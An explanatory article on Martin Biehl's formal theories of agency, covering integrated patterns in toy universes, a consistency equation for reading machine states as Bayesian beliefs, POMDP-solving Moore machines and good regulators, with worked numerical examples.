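# Martin Biehl on formal definitions of agency and systems as Bayesian reasoners

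## Who Martin Biehl is and what he asks

Martin Biehl is a researcher at Cross Labs in Japan who works on the mathematics of agency. He asks what would justify saying that a physical system has beliefs and goals, given the rule by which it changes. People talk this way about each other, dogs, bacteria, chess programs, and occasionally thermostats. A complete physical description of any of these would list its states and the probabilities of moving from one to the next, but would not include the words "belief" or "goal". Either people use those words loosely, or some mathematical property of the states and probabilities justifies them. Biehl has spent about a decade looking for such a property.

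In 2016 and 2017, Biehl worked with Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani, looking for parts of closed systems that might be agents. Since then, mostly with Nathaniel Virgo, Simon McGregor, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci, he has started with a system already separated from its surroundings and asked which descriptions of it as a reasoner are consistent. The later work is easier to follow if one knows the limits of the earlier search.

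### Career, funding and AI safety

Biehl earned his doctorate at the University of Hertfordshire under Polani with the thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017). During his doctorate he made two research stays in Tokyo, one with Ikegami and one with Virgo at the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI), and both became his co-authors. Biehl and Polani's *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) lists his affiliation as Araya, a Tokyo company. By 2022 he was a senior research scientist at Cross Labs, an AI research institute in Kyoto, according to the PhilPeople profile of its research director, *Olaf Witkowski*.

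Virgo and Biehl led the project "Bayesian Agents in a Physical World" from November 2021 to July 2024, with funding from the John Templeton Foundation, an American philanthropy. Their summary, on ELSI's *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World* page, starts from the idea that we have some freedom, though not complete freedom, in describing a system as an agent. Some systems can be consistently described as agents, perhaps in several ways, and others cannot. Virgo and Biehl aimed to map which physical properties go with which descriptions, and to work out how simple components combine into complex agents. They also hoped to help people build better artificial agents, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World* page. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge two Templeton grants, one of them supporting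 Biehl alone.

His documented part in AI safety research is small. In July 2025 the organisers of the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge, a weekend hackathon, announced him as one of eleven mentors. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, held the event with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into the field, and Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. They wanted physicists to supply theory in areas where they thought experiments had advanced faster than theory. One direction they suggested, looking for belief states inside neural networks, is close to Biehl's own subject. He had already moved from Araya to Cross Labs when Araya co-hosted the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in 2023. Conjecture, which organised the conference with Araya, does not name him in its *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. He has made no known public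 statement on the risks of AI.

### Looking for agents inside a closed system

In the introduction to his thesis, Biehl describes a problem that agents pose for anyone who believes in physics. An agent makes things happen, but if the laws of physics determine everything that happens, or at least its probability, nothing is left for the agent to make happen. The laws are also the same in a volume of space with a person in it as in one without. Yet the two volumes clearly differ, and Biehl notes that the one with the person is usually far more dangerous. He planned to explain this difference in toy universes simple enough for proofs, so that he could not fool himself with an account that only seemed compatible with physics.

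The toy universes are multivariate Markov chains. Each consists of variables that have a value at every time step and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next values from the present ones. The Game of Life is a famous example with no randomness. It is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours'. Small shapes called gliders move across the grid. The rule is defined only in terms of cells, though it is tempting to treat a glider as a thing.

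Nothing in the chain marks certain variables as the agent's, and Biehl, Ikegami and Polani explain in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016) why one cannot simply pick some. If a model tracked every particle in the biosphere and we marked those of one bacterium, the bacterium would eventually consist of unmarked particles, because it feeds and excretes, and the marked ones would be drifting in the water. A model built on fields in fixed regions of space has the same problem when the bacterium swims away. And in a history that started slightly differently, there may be no bacterium at that spot. They call this last problem counterfactual variation. It affects any method that divides variables into agent and environment once for all histories, including a proposal by David Krakauer and colleagues that can handle feeding and swimming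 well enough.

Their remedy was to look for agents among patterns instead of variables. A pattern fixes the values of some variables at some times and leaves everything else open, so a glider's whole existence, from its appearance to its collision with something else, can be one pattern. Most patterns are meaningless, but an entity is a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable. A human arm rarely appears without a human body, so the arm raises the probability of the body, while it barely affects the probability of a nearby rock. Half a soap bubble is also rare without the other half, because it lasts only a split second. The same reasoning works across time, since an arm now makes a body a moment later much more likely.

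Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, turned this idea into a number. Cut a pattern x into parts x₁, …, xₙ and compare the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) ]

The result is positive when the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The pattern's complete local integration is the lowest result across all possible ways of cutting it, and the pattern counts as an entity if that value is above zero. A pattern made up of a soap bubble and a rock on the ground would score well on most cuts, but its complete local integration would be almost zero because of the cut between the bubble and the rock.

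Their smallest example, which is small enough to check by hand, has two variables that each take the value 0 or 1 at times 0, 1 and 2. Each variable starts at either value with equal probability, independently of the other, and then never changes.

| Pattern | Probability of the whole | Product of the parts at the worst cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 is 0 at times 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1 bit |
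| Variable 1 is 0 at times 0, 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1 bit |
| Both variables are 0 at time 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0 |
| Both variables are 0 at all three times | 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0 |

Patterns that include both variables always fail, because one of the permitted cuts separates the variables, which are independent of each other. In any one history exactly eight patterns pass, four for each variable, and each scores one bit. The measure therefore puts the boundary between the variables, as one would want, but it also finds more entities than one would want. "Variable 1 is 0 at times 0 and 2" passes even though it skips time 1, and so does every other two-step piece of the three-step pattern. The three researchers grant that such pieces may be less expected. They speculate that entities inside entities might one day correspond to something like cells in an animal, though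 they consider this example far too simple for that comparison.

A second version adds noise. At each step, the pair of values stays the same with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the three other pairs with probability 0.01. In a history without jumps, the eight original entities remain, with scores more than ten times that of any new entity. New entities appear because a single jump can change both variables. For example, the pattern "both variables are 0 at times 0 and 1" has probability 0.2425, while the probabilities of the two variables' separate patterns multiply to 0.2401. This gives the pattern a score of about 0.014 bits, so it strictly meets the criterion for an entity. One could require a higher score, but the theory doesn't specify how high.

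The main theorem of *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* gives entities a second characterisation. Each way of cutting an entire history into pieces has a score, which is lower when the pieces are closer to independent or more unfavourable to one another. Among the cuts that reach a given low score, only those that no finer cut equals or beats are kept. Their pieces are always entities or single values, and every entity in the history appears in some such cut. This mathematical result is somewhat surprising, but whether it shows that the measure picks out the right things is a separate question. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani knew of no problem to which these entities are the best solution, and they say that without one the entities might be "artefacts of an ill-conceived conceptual approach".

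Experiments have not helped much, mainly because they require so much computation. Even the six values in the two-variable example can be cut in 203 ways. For the Game of Life, Biehl and colleagues used a four-by-four grid with wrap-around edges in 2016 and tried only the finest cut, into single cells, so a positive score there is necessary for an entity but far from sufficient. An all-white stretch of three time steps scored 4.9, while the highest-scoring stretch reached 85.4. When they moved the starting position down by one cell, the best pattern they had found moved down with it and kept its score of 54.4, while the same pattern of fixed cells left in the old place fell to 39.8. This checks that the method can follow a pattern to a new position, but the result was almost guaranteed on a grid without edges. They had hoped to see well-known shapes such as the blinker emerge, but did not,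 and called the results inconclusive. The best test would be to collide two gliders and use the measure to determine whether one has absorbed the other or both have ended and a third has begun, but that required too much computation.

### Actions and perceptions

A soap bubble is an entity but not an agent. Following a common definition, Biehl also requires an agent to act, perceive and pursue goals. Action is awkward to define here because an entity is a pattern that already includes everything it will ever do. Biehl and Polani therefore compare possible histories. An entity acts at time t if some other possible history contains an entity that occupies the same variables at t, in identical surroundings at t, but differs from the original entity at t + 1. The surroundings are then not enough to predict which of the two futures will follow. On their account, this unpredictability distinguishes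 an action from an event such as a sunrise, and they can state it without defining an observer.

This notion of action requires little. In the example of the two noiseless variables, take two possible histories in which variable 2 is the same, but variable 1 is 0 throughout the first and 1 throughout the second. The surroundings match at time 0 and the entities differ at time 1, so variable 1 counts as acting in the first history merely by staying at 0. Purely random events also count as actions. Biehl and Polani acknowledge the problem with randomness and leave it to a good criterion for entities, or a later definition of goals, to rule such cases out.

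To define perception, they fix the entity's past up to time t and consider all the entities that share it. These may continue in different ways at t + 1. Two states of the surroundings count as the same perception if each continuation has the same probability under both. If a bacterium responds to sugar but not to light, a bright sugary spot and a dark sugary spot are the same perception for it. Variable 2 never affects variable 1, so all of variable 2's states are a single perception. The definition yields a unique set of perceptions only if no single history contains two entities that share a past and then differ.

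Both definitions agree with existing ones in the standard set-up, where the modeller chooses in advance one random process as the agent's memory and another as its environment. In that set-up, perceptions are the usual sensor values, and actions are possible at a given time exactly when the environment's present state leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state. Earlier researchers had proposed this condition as one component of autonomy.

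### From patterns to beliefs

This early work proposes an answer to where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, in both space and time. It leaves out goals, as Biehl says in the thesis, and doesn't explain what an agent's states mean. Biehl and Polani define a perception as an effect of the surroundings on the entity, but a footprint is also an effect. The theory gives no basis for saying that a bacterium in a certain state takes sugar to be nearby, let alone that it is 70 per cent sure.

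Percentages of that kind are what Bayesian reasoning deals in. Suppose an angler wants to know whether there is a shoal under the boat. The shoal is a hidden state: it affects what the angler observes, but the angler cannot see it. She starts out at 50 per cent. With a shoal below, the chance of a bite in any given minute is 0.6; without one it is 0.2. Bayes' rule says how a bite should change her mind. Multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

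0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

But fish move, so suppose that each minute there is a 10 per cent chance that a shoal leaves or, if there was none, that one arrives. Before the next observation, the angler should therefore lower her 75 per cent to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. A minute without a bite then lowers it to about 54 per cent. Bayesian filtering repeats these two steps, one for the change in the world and one for the new evidence. It needs a model, meaning an assumed rule for how the hidden state changes and produces observations. The angler's updating is correct relative to her model even if the model is wrong about the lake.

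Unlike an angler, a bacterium or a circuit cannot report its percentages, so somebody else has to ascribe them. Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a person playing against a chess program supposes that it wants to win and has noticed her undefended rook, rather than working out the voltages in the chip. For Dennett, treating a system this way is justified by how well it predicts what the system does. Biehl and his later co-authors agree that beliefs belong to an interpretation of the system, but they also require the interpretation to fit the system's internal changes. As inputs move the system from one internal state to the next, the beliefs that an interpretation map assigns to those states have to change as filtering requires.

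## When a machine's states can be read as beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) wrote this requirement as an equation in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. The equation determines whether a proposed way of reading a machine's states as beliefs fits that machine. They look only at how inputs change what a system could be said to believe and leave action for later, which is why the title says "reasoners".

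### The consistency equation

Here, a machine consists of a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and input. The definition does not include the world that produces the inputs.

An interpretation adds an interpretation map ψ and a model κ. The map attaches a belief to every internal state, and ψ(h | y) is the probability of hidden state h under the belief attached to internal state y. The model is the assumed rule for the world, and κ(h′, s | h) is the probability that a world in hidden state h produces input s and changes to hidden state h′.

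Now suppose that input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, meaning that this transition has a probability above zero. The interpretation is consistent if, for every such transition and every h′,

P(s | y) × ψ(h′ | y′) = Σₕ ψ(h | y) × κ(h′, s | h)

Here P(s | y) is the probability of input s under the old belief and the model, and the sum runs over all hidden states h. Dividing both sides by P(s | y) leaves the belief that the map attaches to the new state on the left and the posterior on the right, so the two must be equal. The posterior is the belief that filtering prescribes for someone who held the old belief and then received s.

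A bite raised the angler's belief in a shoal from 50 to 70 per cent. Suppose a gadget on her boat registers bites, and an interpretation that uses her model attaches a 50 per cent belief to the gadget's current state. The interpretation must then attach a 70 per cent belief to any state that a bite can move the gadget into. (In the equation, the right-hand side is 0.28 and P(s | y) is 0.4.) The gadget only has to move between the right states, because whoever proposes the interpretation does the arithmetic.

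Virgo and colleagues prove that if a deterministic machine's beliefs update correctly at every single step, then after any sequence of inputs that the model allows, the machine ends in a state whose belief matches the result of filtering the whole sequence. They expect this to hold for machines with randomness, but do not prove it.

Engineers already build machines that satisfy the equation. They start with a model, choose a family of beliefs in which updating one member always gives another, and store only the numbers that identify the current member. The Kalman filter, for example, tracks a moving object by storing the centre and spread of a bell curve. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, later described such a device as a machine that maps onto an ideal one, whose internal states are the probability distributions themselves. In the 2021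 paper, by contrast, the machine is given, and the problem is to find which models and maps would fit it.

### A counter that can be read as identifying a coin

One of the paper's examples is a counter with no obvious connection to probability. It stores a single whole number k, the number of +1 inputs it has received minus the number of −1 inputs.

Suppose, though, that somebody is tossing one of two coins to produce the inputs. Coin A gives +1 with probability 0.75 and coin B gives +1 with probability 0.25. The hidden state is which coin it is, and since this never changes, filtering reduces to Bayes' rule. The following interpretation map is consistent:

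ψ(A | k) = 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ)

The easiest way to check it is with odds. At k, the odds on coin A are 3ᵏ to 1. A +1 is three times as probable with coin A as with coin B, so it should multiply the odds by three, and 3ᵏ⁺¹ to 1 is exactly what the map attaches to the counter's next state. A −1 should divide the odds by three, and it does. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix contains a slip: its two beliefs add up to one half, and the sign of k is reversed.)

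The inputs +1, +1, −1 therefore take the belief in coin A from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.9, then back to 0.75. Sixty +1s and fifty-eight −1s would leave the counter at 2, so the belief would be 0.9, the same as after two +1s alone. This is correct for these two coins because each −1 exactly cancels one +1.

Other pairs of coins fail the test. Suppose coin B is fair, while coin A still gives +1 with probability 0.75. One +1 followed by one −1 returns the counter to its starting state, but these results multiply the odds on coin A by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a belief of 0.5 in coin A should fall to about 0.43. The same state would have to represent two different beliefs. Only someone already certain which coin it was could keep the same belief. The counter's dynamics therefore limit what it can be said to infer.

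### More than one interpretation

The same counter can have more than one consistent interpretation, however. If coin A gives +1 with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1, a +1 multiplies the odds of coin A by nine and a −1 divides them by nine. Mapping the count k to a probability of 9ᵏ / (1 + 9ᵏ) for coin A is then also consistent.

| Input | k | Belief in coin A (coins 0.75 and 0.25) | Belief in coin A (coins 0.9 and 0.1) |
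|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| +1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The two interpretations also give different forecasts. At k = 1, the probability of another +1 is 0.625 under the first and 0.82 under the second. No measurement of how the counter counts could favour either forecast, because counting is all it does. The starting belief isn't fixed either, since odds of 3ᵏ to 9 also triple with every +1 but put the belief in coin A at 0.1 when k is zero.

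Virgo and colleagues also consider a machine that stores the two counts separately, each starting from one. Under a textbook interpretation, the machine estimates the bias of a single coin, with every bias equally probable at the start. After +1, +1, −1 the stored counts are 3 and 2, and the expected probability of another +1 is 3/5. The two-coin interpretation can also be applied to this machine, because the difference between the counts behaves like k. Under that interpretation, the machine assigns a probability of 75 per cent to coin A. The same internal state can therefore be read as a belief about a continuous quantity or about which of two coins is in use.

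There is also a more deflationary interpretation. Suppose the hidden state is the score in some game, where +1 means a point gained and −1 a point lost, and each k represents complete certainty that the score is k. This interpretation is consistent, and every deterministic machine has one like it, in which the hidden world changes exactly as the machine does and each internal state represents certainty that the world is in the matching state. If the machine has at least two states, the interpretation is non-trivial, because different states represent different beliefs. So the fact that a deterministic machine has a non-trivial interpretation is very weak evidence that it does anything we would ordinarily call reasoning. It is more interesting to ask which particular interpretations the machine allows.

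Trivial interpretations are cheaper still. Every machine has one, since a model with only one possible hidden state leaves nothing to be uncertain about.

Whether an interpretation is consistent is an empirical question, because one can in principle measure how the machine changes. Which consistent interpretation to adopt is partly a choice, though Virgo and colleagues leave open that something beyond the internal dynamics could decide it, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. In their later paper on regulators, they say more firmly that the choice "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself".

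### Beliefs that are consistent and false

None of these checks involved the real source of the inputs. Suppose the inputs come from a coin that gives +1 with probability 0.6, and a hundred tosses bring sixty +1s and forty −1s. The counter then stands at 20, and under the original interpretation the odds on coin A are 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Each Bayesian update was correct, but the conclusion is wrong because the model allowed only two coins and the inputs came from neither.

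The model can also be wrong about the structure of the world. If the inputs alternate between +1 and −1, an observer could soon predict the next one perfectly. But the counter keeps switching between 0 and 1, and the belief in coin A between 0.5 and 0.75. The interpretation treats the inputs as independent tosses, so the pattern never counts as evidence that they are anything else.

Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow a reasoner's beliefs to be false. People can reason correctly from mistaken assumptions, and a system that reasons correctly in one environment might be moved to another where the same inferences fail. If the definition required true beliefs, the system would stop qualifying as a reasoner as soon as it was moved, even if nothing inside it had changed. The free energy principle, by contrast, derives the model from the real environment. *Information mechanics* (2026) draws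 the same distinction for Bayesian inference in general, where correct updating guarantees internal coherence but not an accurate picture of the environment, and extends it to approximate methods.

A false model can also cause difficulty by ruling out an input that then arrives. For example, a machine may have three states and two inputs, 1 and 2. Under its model, the input always reveals which of two hidden states the world is in, and the hidden state never changes. The machine's first state carries a fifty-fifty belief about the hidden state. From there, input 1 leads to the second state, which carries certainty that the hidden state is 1, and input 2 leads to the third, which carries certainty that it is 2. If the machine is in its second state and input 2 arrives, the belief carried by that state gave the input a probability of zero. Both sides of the consistency equation are then zero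 whatever belief the next state carries, so any belief may follow.

The next state may even be random. Virgo and colleagues compare this to logic, where any statement follows from a contradiction. They regard it as the smallest assumption they could make, and mention stricter alternatives, such as conditions that would make beliefs sensible even after an "impossible" input. But under this rule, the more inputs a model rules out, the fewer of the machine's transitions have to satisfy the equation.

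### Why noise leaves only trivial interpretations

The consistency equation applies to every transition with a probability above zero, so an extremely rare transition has to meet the same standard as one that happens every time.

Suppose that every transition is possible: whatever the state and the input, the machine has some chance of moving to any state. Then for a machine with finitely many states and inputs, only trivial interpretations exist. The proof is short:

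1. Pick any internal state y. The probabilities that its belief and the model give to the possible inputs add up to one, so at least one input s has a probability above zero.
2. For that input, Bayes' rule fixes a single posterior, which depends only on y, s and the model.
3. The machine can move from y to every state when it receives s, so every state must carry that posterior.
4. All states therefore carry the same belief, which makes the interpretation trivial.

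The same argument works for the counter, although it has infinitely many states. Suppose that once in a trillion steps a fault replaces k with a random whole number, and that every whole number has some chance of coming up. A person could watch the counter for years without noticing the fault. But a +1 at k = 0 can now lead to any whole number, such as 7 or −40, so every state must carry the same belief. The sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 is no longer consistent, and neither is any other interpretation in which the count carries information.

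The noise can cause problems without reaching every state. Suppose instead that the counter occasionally misses an input and stays where it is. A +1 at k can then move the counter to k + 1 or leave it at k, so with the coins from the original example, neighbouring states must share a belief, and therefore all states must share the same one. A belief that never changes is correct for those coins only if it was certain from the start.

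This is a serious limitation for a theory about physical systems. Cells and circuits are noisy, so a realistic description often gives small probabilities to transitions that an idealised one leaves out. Two descriptions of the same circuit that differ by one part in a trillion can then lead to opposite conclusions about whether its states can carry informative beliefs.

A machine can still satisfy the equation if it jumps at random only between states that carry the same belief, or after an input that the model rules out, as the three-state machine may. The second exception offers a way to save the coin interpretation. One can treat each fault in the counter as an extra input, which makes the counter deterministic again, and adopt a model in which faults never happen. The equation then holds, but only because it does not constrain which belief follows a fault.

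### The missing equation for approximate inference

Virgo and colleagues call the need for impossible transitions "a fairly strong constraint". Their equation describes exact Bayesian reasoning. They expect approximate reasoning to have its own consistency equation, perhaps based on minimising free energy, but they do not write one down. This is a reasonable reply, since hardly anybody would expect a bacterium to apply Bayes' rule without error, but the form of the new equation matters a great deal.

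Variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayes' rule when the exact calculation is too hard, offers an obvious candidate. In the version that *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) describes, a reasoner's beliefs are restricted to a manageable family, such as bell curves. After each input, the reasoner adopts the member of the family with the lowest variational free energy, which measures how far a belief is from the exact update of the previous approximate belief. Replacing Bayes' rule with this rule would extend the definition to machines whose states cannot represent the exact posterior.

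Using an approximate method would not solve the problem of noise. The proof above uses only one property of Bayes' rule, that the old belief and the input together determine a single new belief. The same four steps therefore work for any approximate method that also gives a single answer. Allowing a margin of error does not help much either if every possible transition must stay within it, because a fault can lead to any state, so all the beliefs would have to lie close together. A condition that allows rare faults has to weight errors by how often they occur, using the transition probabilities that the exact equation leaves out.

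Biehl's group has since loosened the equation in a different way, by replacing probabilities with sets of possibilities. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) assign each internal state a set of hidden states that might be the true one. In the paper on regulators, Virgo and colleagues also allow an update to lose information. Suppose a ball is in box 1, 2 or 3, and the input reveals that it is not in box 1. The ideal new belief is "box 2 or 3". The next state may also carry the vaguer belief "box 1, 2 or 3", but not the belief "box 2", because the evidence does not support it.

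This relaxes the requirement that the new belief match the ideal one exactly, but only by letting it leave open extra possibilities, and only for deterministic machines. Virgo and colleagues say that extending their results to machines with random transitions "is not obvious", though a version that only distinguishes possible transitions from impossible ones would be straightforward. Even in that version, noise that could move the machine to any state would be a problem. Every state's belief would have to include every hidden state that any earlier belief and any input had left open, so the machine could not retain anything it had learned.

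Other research comes close to the missing equation. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) gives general recipes for turning a statistical model into a dynamical system that performs approximate inference, so it starts from the model, as an engineer would. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025), whose corresponding author is Baltieri, starts from the idea that brain states can be interpreted as if the brain had a model, and treats approximate inference as minimising free energy. However, it is mainly about how such a model has to relate to the real environment, and it concludes that the two can produce the same observations without sharing a structure.

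Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied inexact updating in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict sequences produced by simple hidden processes. Because they knew the processes, they could work out the ideal beliefs and compare them with the networks' internal activity. The networks carried out a partial version of Bayesian updating. The researchers changed the equations for optimal prediction to fit the limits of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a sequence, and could then predict the geometry of the networks' activity in detail. This supports the hope that inexact reasoners follow equations of their own, but these equations cover only one architecture and one family of processes,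 whereas the 2021 equation applies to any machine.

No known later work gives a general consistency equation for approximate inference in noisy machines. Anyone applying the exact equation to a cell or a circuit usually has to choose an idealised description first, and the beliefs they find may depend on which rare transitions they leave out.

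## Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs does not act on them. Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals and actions in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They start from a Moore machine, which also produces an output that depends only on its current state, and interpret its outputs as actions. The machine counts as an agent, relative to a chosen decision problem, if its states carry correctly updated beliefs about that problem and its output is always the best action for the current belief.

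Biehl and Virgo chose these ingredients because they allow a precise definition. A Moore machine is also general enough to represent the computers that control most artificial agents. Biehl and Virgo do not think living things work quite as the definition describes, and they do not argue that every agent is rational.

### The decision problem

The decision problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Suppose the angler can now either keep fishing or move the boat. Her POMDP has these parts:

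- the hidden states h (a shoal under the boat, or none)
- the actions a (fish or move)
- the sensor values s (a bite or no bite)
- a model κ(h′, s | h, a), which gives the probability that the hidden state changes from h to h′ and produces s when she takes action a
- a reward r(h, a) for taking action a in hidden state h, such as the value of the likely catch minus the cost of fuel.

The model differs from the one in the 2021 definition only in that it depends on the action. If b is her belief before she acts, her belief afterwards is

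b′(h′) = Σₕ b(h) × κ(h′, s | h, a) / P(s | b, a)

where P(s | b, a) is the probability that her old belief and the model gave to s. Call this new belief f(b, a, s).

Her goal is the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If V(b) is the highest total she can expect starting from belief b, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

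V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₕ b(h) × r(h, a) + γ × Σₛ P(s | b, a) × V(f(b, a, s)) ]

The first sum is the reward she can expect now from an action. The second is the average, over the beliefs she might hold next, of the highest total reward she can expect from each. For each belief, the optimal policy π* picks the action that maximizes the whole expression in brackets.

A Moore machine with interpretation map ψ solves the POMDP if its beliefs update as above and, for every internal state m,

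output(m) = π*(ψ(m))

The standard engineering solution to a POMDP automatically satisfies Biehl and Virgo's definition, because it amounts to a Moore machine whose internal states are the beliefs themselves. The definition also covers machines whose states only stand for beliefs.

The machine never observes the reward. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm usually receives a reward signal and adjusts the system accordingly, but here the reward function is part of the interpretation, like the hidden states. The action that is best according to the model may be a poor choice in the actual environment, for the same reason that consistent beliefs may be false. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden state, though its "actions" then exist only in the interpretation.

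### Sondik's problem

To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from an example problem in Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). The problem has two hidden states, two actions and two inputs. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. Under the interpretation map, m is the believed probability of hidden state 1. The machine outputs action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

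The rule for changing m does not mention beliefs. When m is below 0.1188, for example, input 1 changes it to 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2. From m = 0.1 this gives 0.228. These are the probabilities that the interpretation assumes:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next hidden state is 1, if the present one is 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Next hidden state is 1, if the present one is 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Input is 1, if the next hidden state is 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
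| Input is 1, if the next hidden state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At m = 0.1 the machine takes action 1. The probability that the next hidden state is 1 is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. After input 1, Bayes' rule gives

0.47 × 0.2 / (0.47 × 0.2 + 0.53 × 0.6) = 0.228

which is where the machine's own rule took it. Now m is above the switching point, so the machine takes action 2. If input 2 follows, both the machine's rule and Bayes' rule give 0.109, and the machine returns to action 1. Its actions so far are 1, 2, 1.

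Whether these actions are optimal depends on the rewards, and the paper's table of rewards needs correcting. For hidden states 1 and 2, it lists rewards of 4 and −4 for action 1, and 0 and −3 for action 2. With these rewards, action 1 would be better when hidden state 1 is certain, but the machine takes action 2. Sondik's paper is about minimising costs, and the policy makes sense if the numbers are costs. The rewards should therefore be −4 and 4 for action 1, and 0 and 3 for action 2.

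With those signs and a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman equation gives these totals:

| m | Total if it takes action 1 now | Total if it takes action 2 now | Machine's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 18.65 | 18.41 | 1 |
| 0.228 | 17.74 | 17.98 | 2 |
| 0.109 | 18.59 | 18.38 | 1 |

All three actions are optimal. The totals include future earnings, which can change which action is best. At m = 0.18, action 1 would earn slightly more immediately (2.56 against 2.46), but action 2 has the higher total (18.14 against 18.08).

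The second slip is that, with the probabilities in the paper's table, the best point to switch actions is about 0.164, not 0.1188. From m = 0.6, for instance, input 2 takes the machine to 0.124, where it outputs action 2 although action 1 would have a slightly higher total. The likely cause is that two pairs of probabilities are the wrong way round. Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* reprints Sondik's problem with 0.8 where Biehl and Virgo have 0.2 in the action 1 column, both for staying in hidden state 1 and for receiving input 1 there. With Hansen's probabilities and the signs reversed, the switch is at 0.119.

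So the printed machine updates its beliefs using one set of probabilities but switches actions at the point that is correct for a different set. Strictly, it does not solve the POMDP in the table. Either moving the switching point to 0.164 or recalculating the updates from Hansen's probabilities would fix this. The mismatch does not affect the definition.

### What counts as an agent under this definition

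Every deterministic Moore machine solves some POMDP. In the interpretation from the previous section, a hidden world changes exactly as the machine does, and each internal state represents certainty about the matching state of that world. If the reward is 1 for the output the machine produces in that state and 0 for any other, its output is always optimal. A vending machine, for example, can be interpreted as having the goal of behaving exactly as vending machines do.

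This makes the label "agent" nearly uninformative for deterministic machines. It is more informative to ask whether a machine solves a particular POMDP that someone had a reason to consider, such as Sondik's, which most machines do not solve.

Noise causes the opposite problem. As the previous section showed, if noise can move a finite machine from any state to any other on any input, all its states must carry the same belief. The optimal policy assigns one action to each belief, so the machine's output must be the same in every state. A chess computer with a one-in-a-trillion chance of jumping from any memory state to any other would therefore solve no POMDP, because its moves differ between states. This is arguably a worse result than the one for the vending machine, since a chess computer is a standard example of something people usefully treat as having goals.

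### Regulators and their models

Many systems that people describe as having goals only have to keep something within bounds, and requiring them to maximise anything seems excessive. A thermostat is the usual example. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of their 1970 paper on such systems that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They meant, roughly, that the regulator behaves like a simplified copy of the regulated system.

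Their theorem doesn't quite show this, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper on regulators. A more complicated regulator could do equally well without being a model. Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci therefore replaced the simplified copy with an interpretation in terms of beliefs, and proved a theorem that applies to every regulator that is good in their sense.

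The regulator is a deterministic Moore machine, and its environment is a second deterministic machine. At each step the regulator acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor value, and the regulator changes state. An observer chooses a good set, which contains the combinations of regulator state and environment state that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the combined system never leaves once inside. The regulator is good if at least one regulating set exists, so it only has to succeed from some starting points.

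Suppose, for example, that a thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports only whether the new temperature is at least 21 degrees. If it is, the thermostat switches to off. Otherwise, it switches to on. The good set contains every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees.

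If the thermostat is off at 21 degrees, the room cools to 20 and the thermostat switches on. The room then warms to 21 and the thermostat switches off again. These two combinations of thermostat state and temperature, off at 21 and on at 20, form a regulating set. A larger regulating set includes every starting combination from which the room stays within bounds.

To turn a regulating set into beliefs, Virgo and colleagues attribute to each state of the regulator the set of environment states that the regulating set pairs with it. They do the same with the good set to get goals:

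| Thermostat's state | Belief from the small regulating set | Belief from the largest regulating set | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 21 degrees | 20 to 25 degrees | 19 to 25 degrees |
| On | 20 degrees | 19 to 24 degrees | 19 to 25 degrees |

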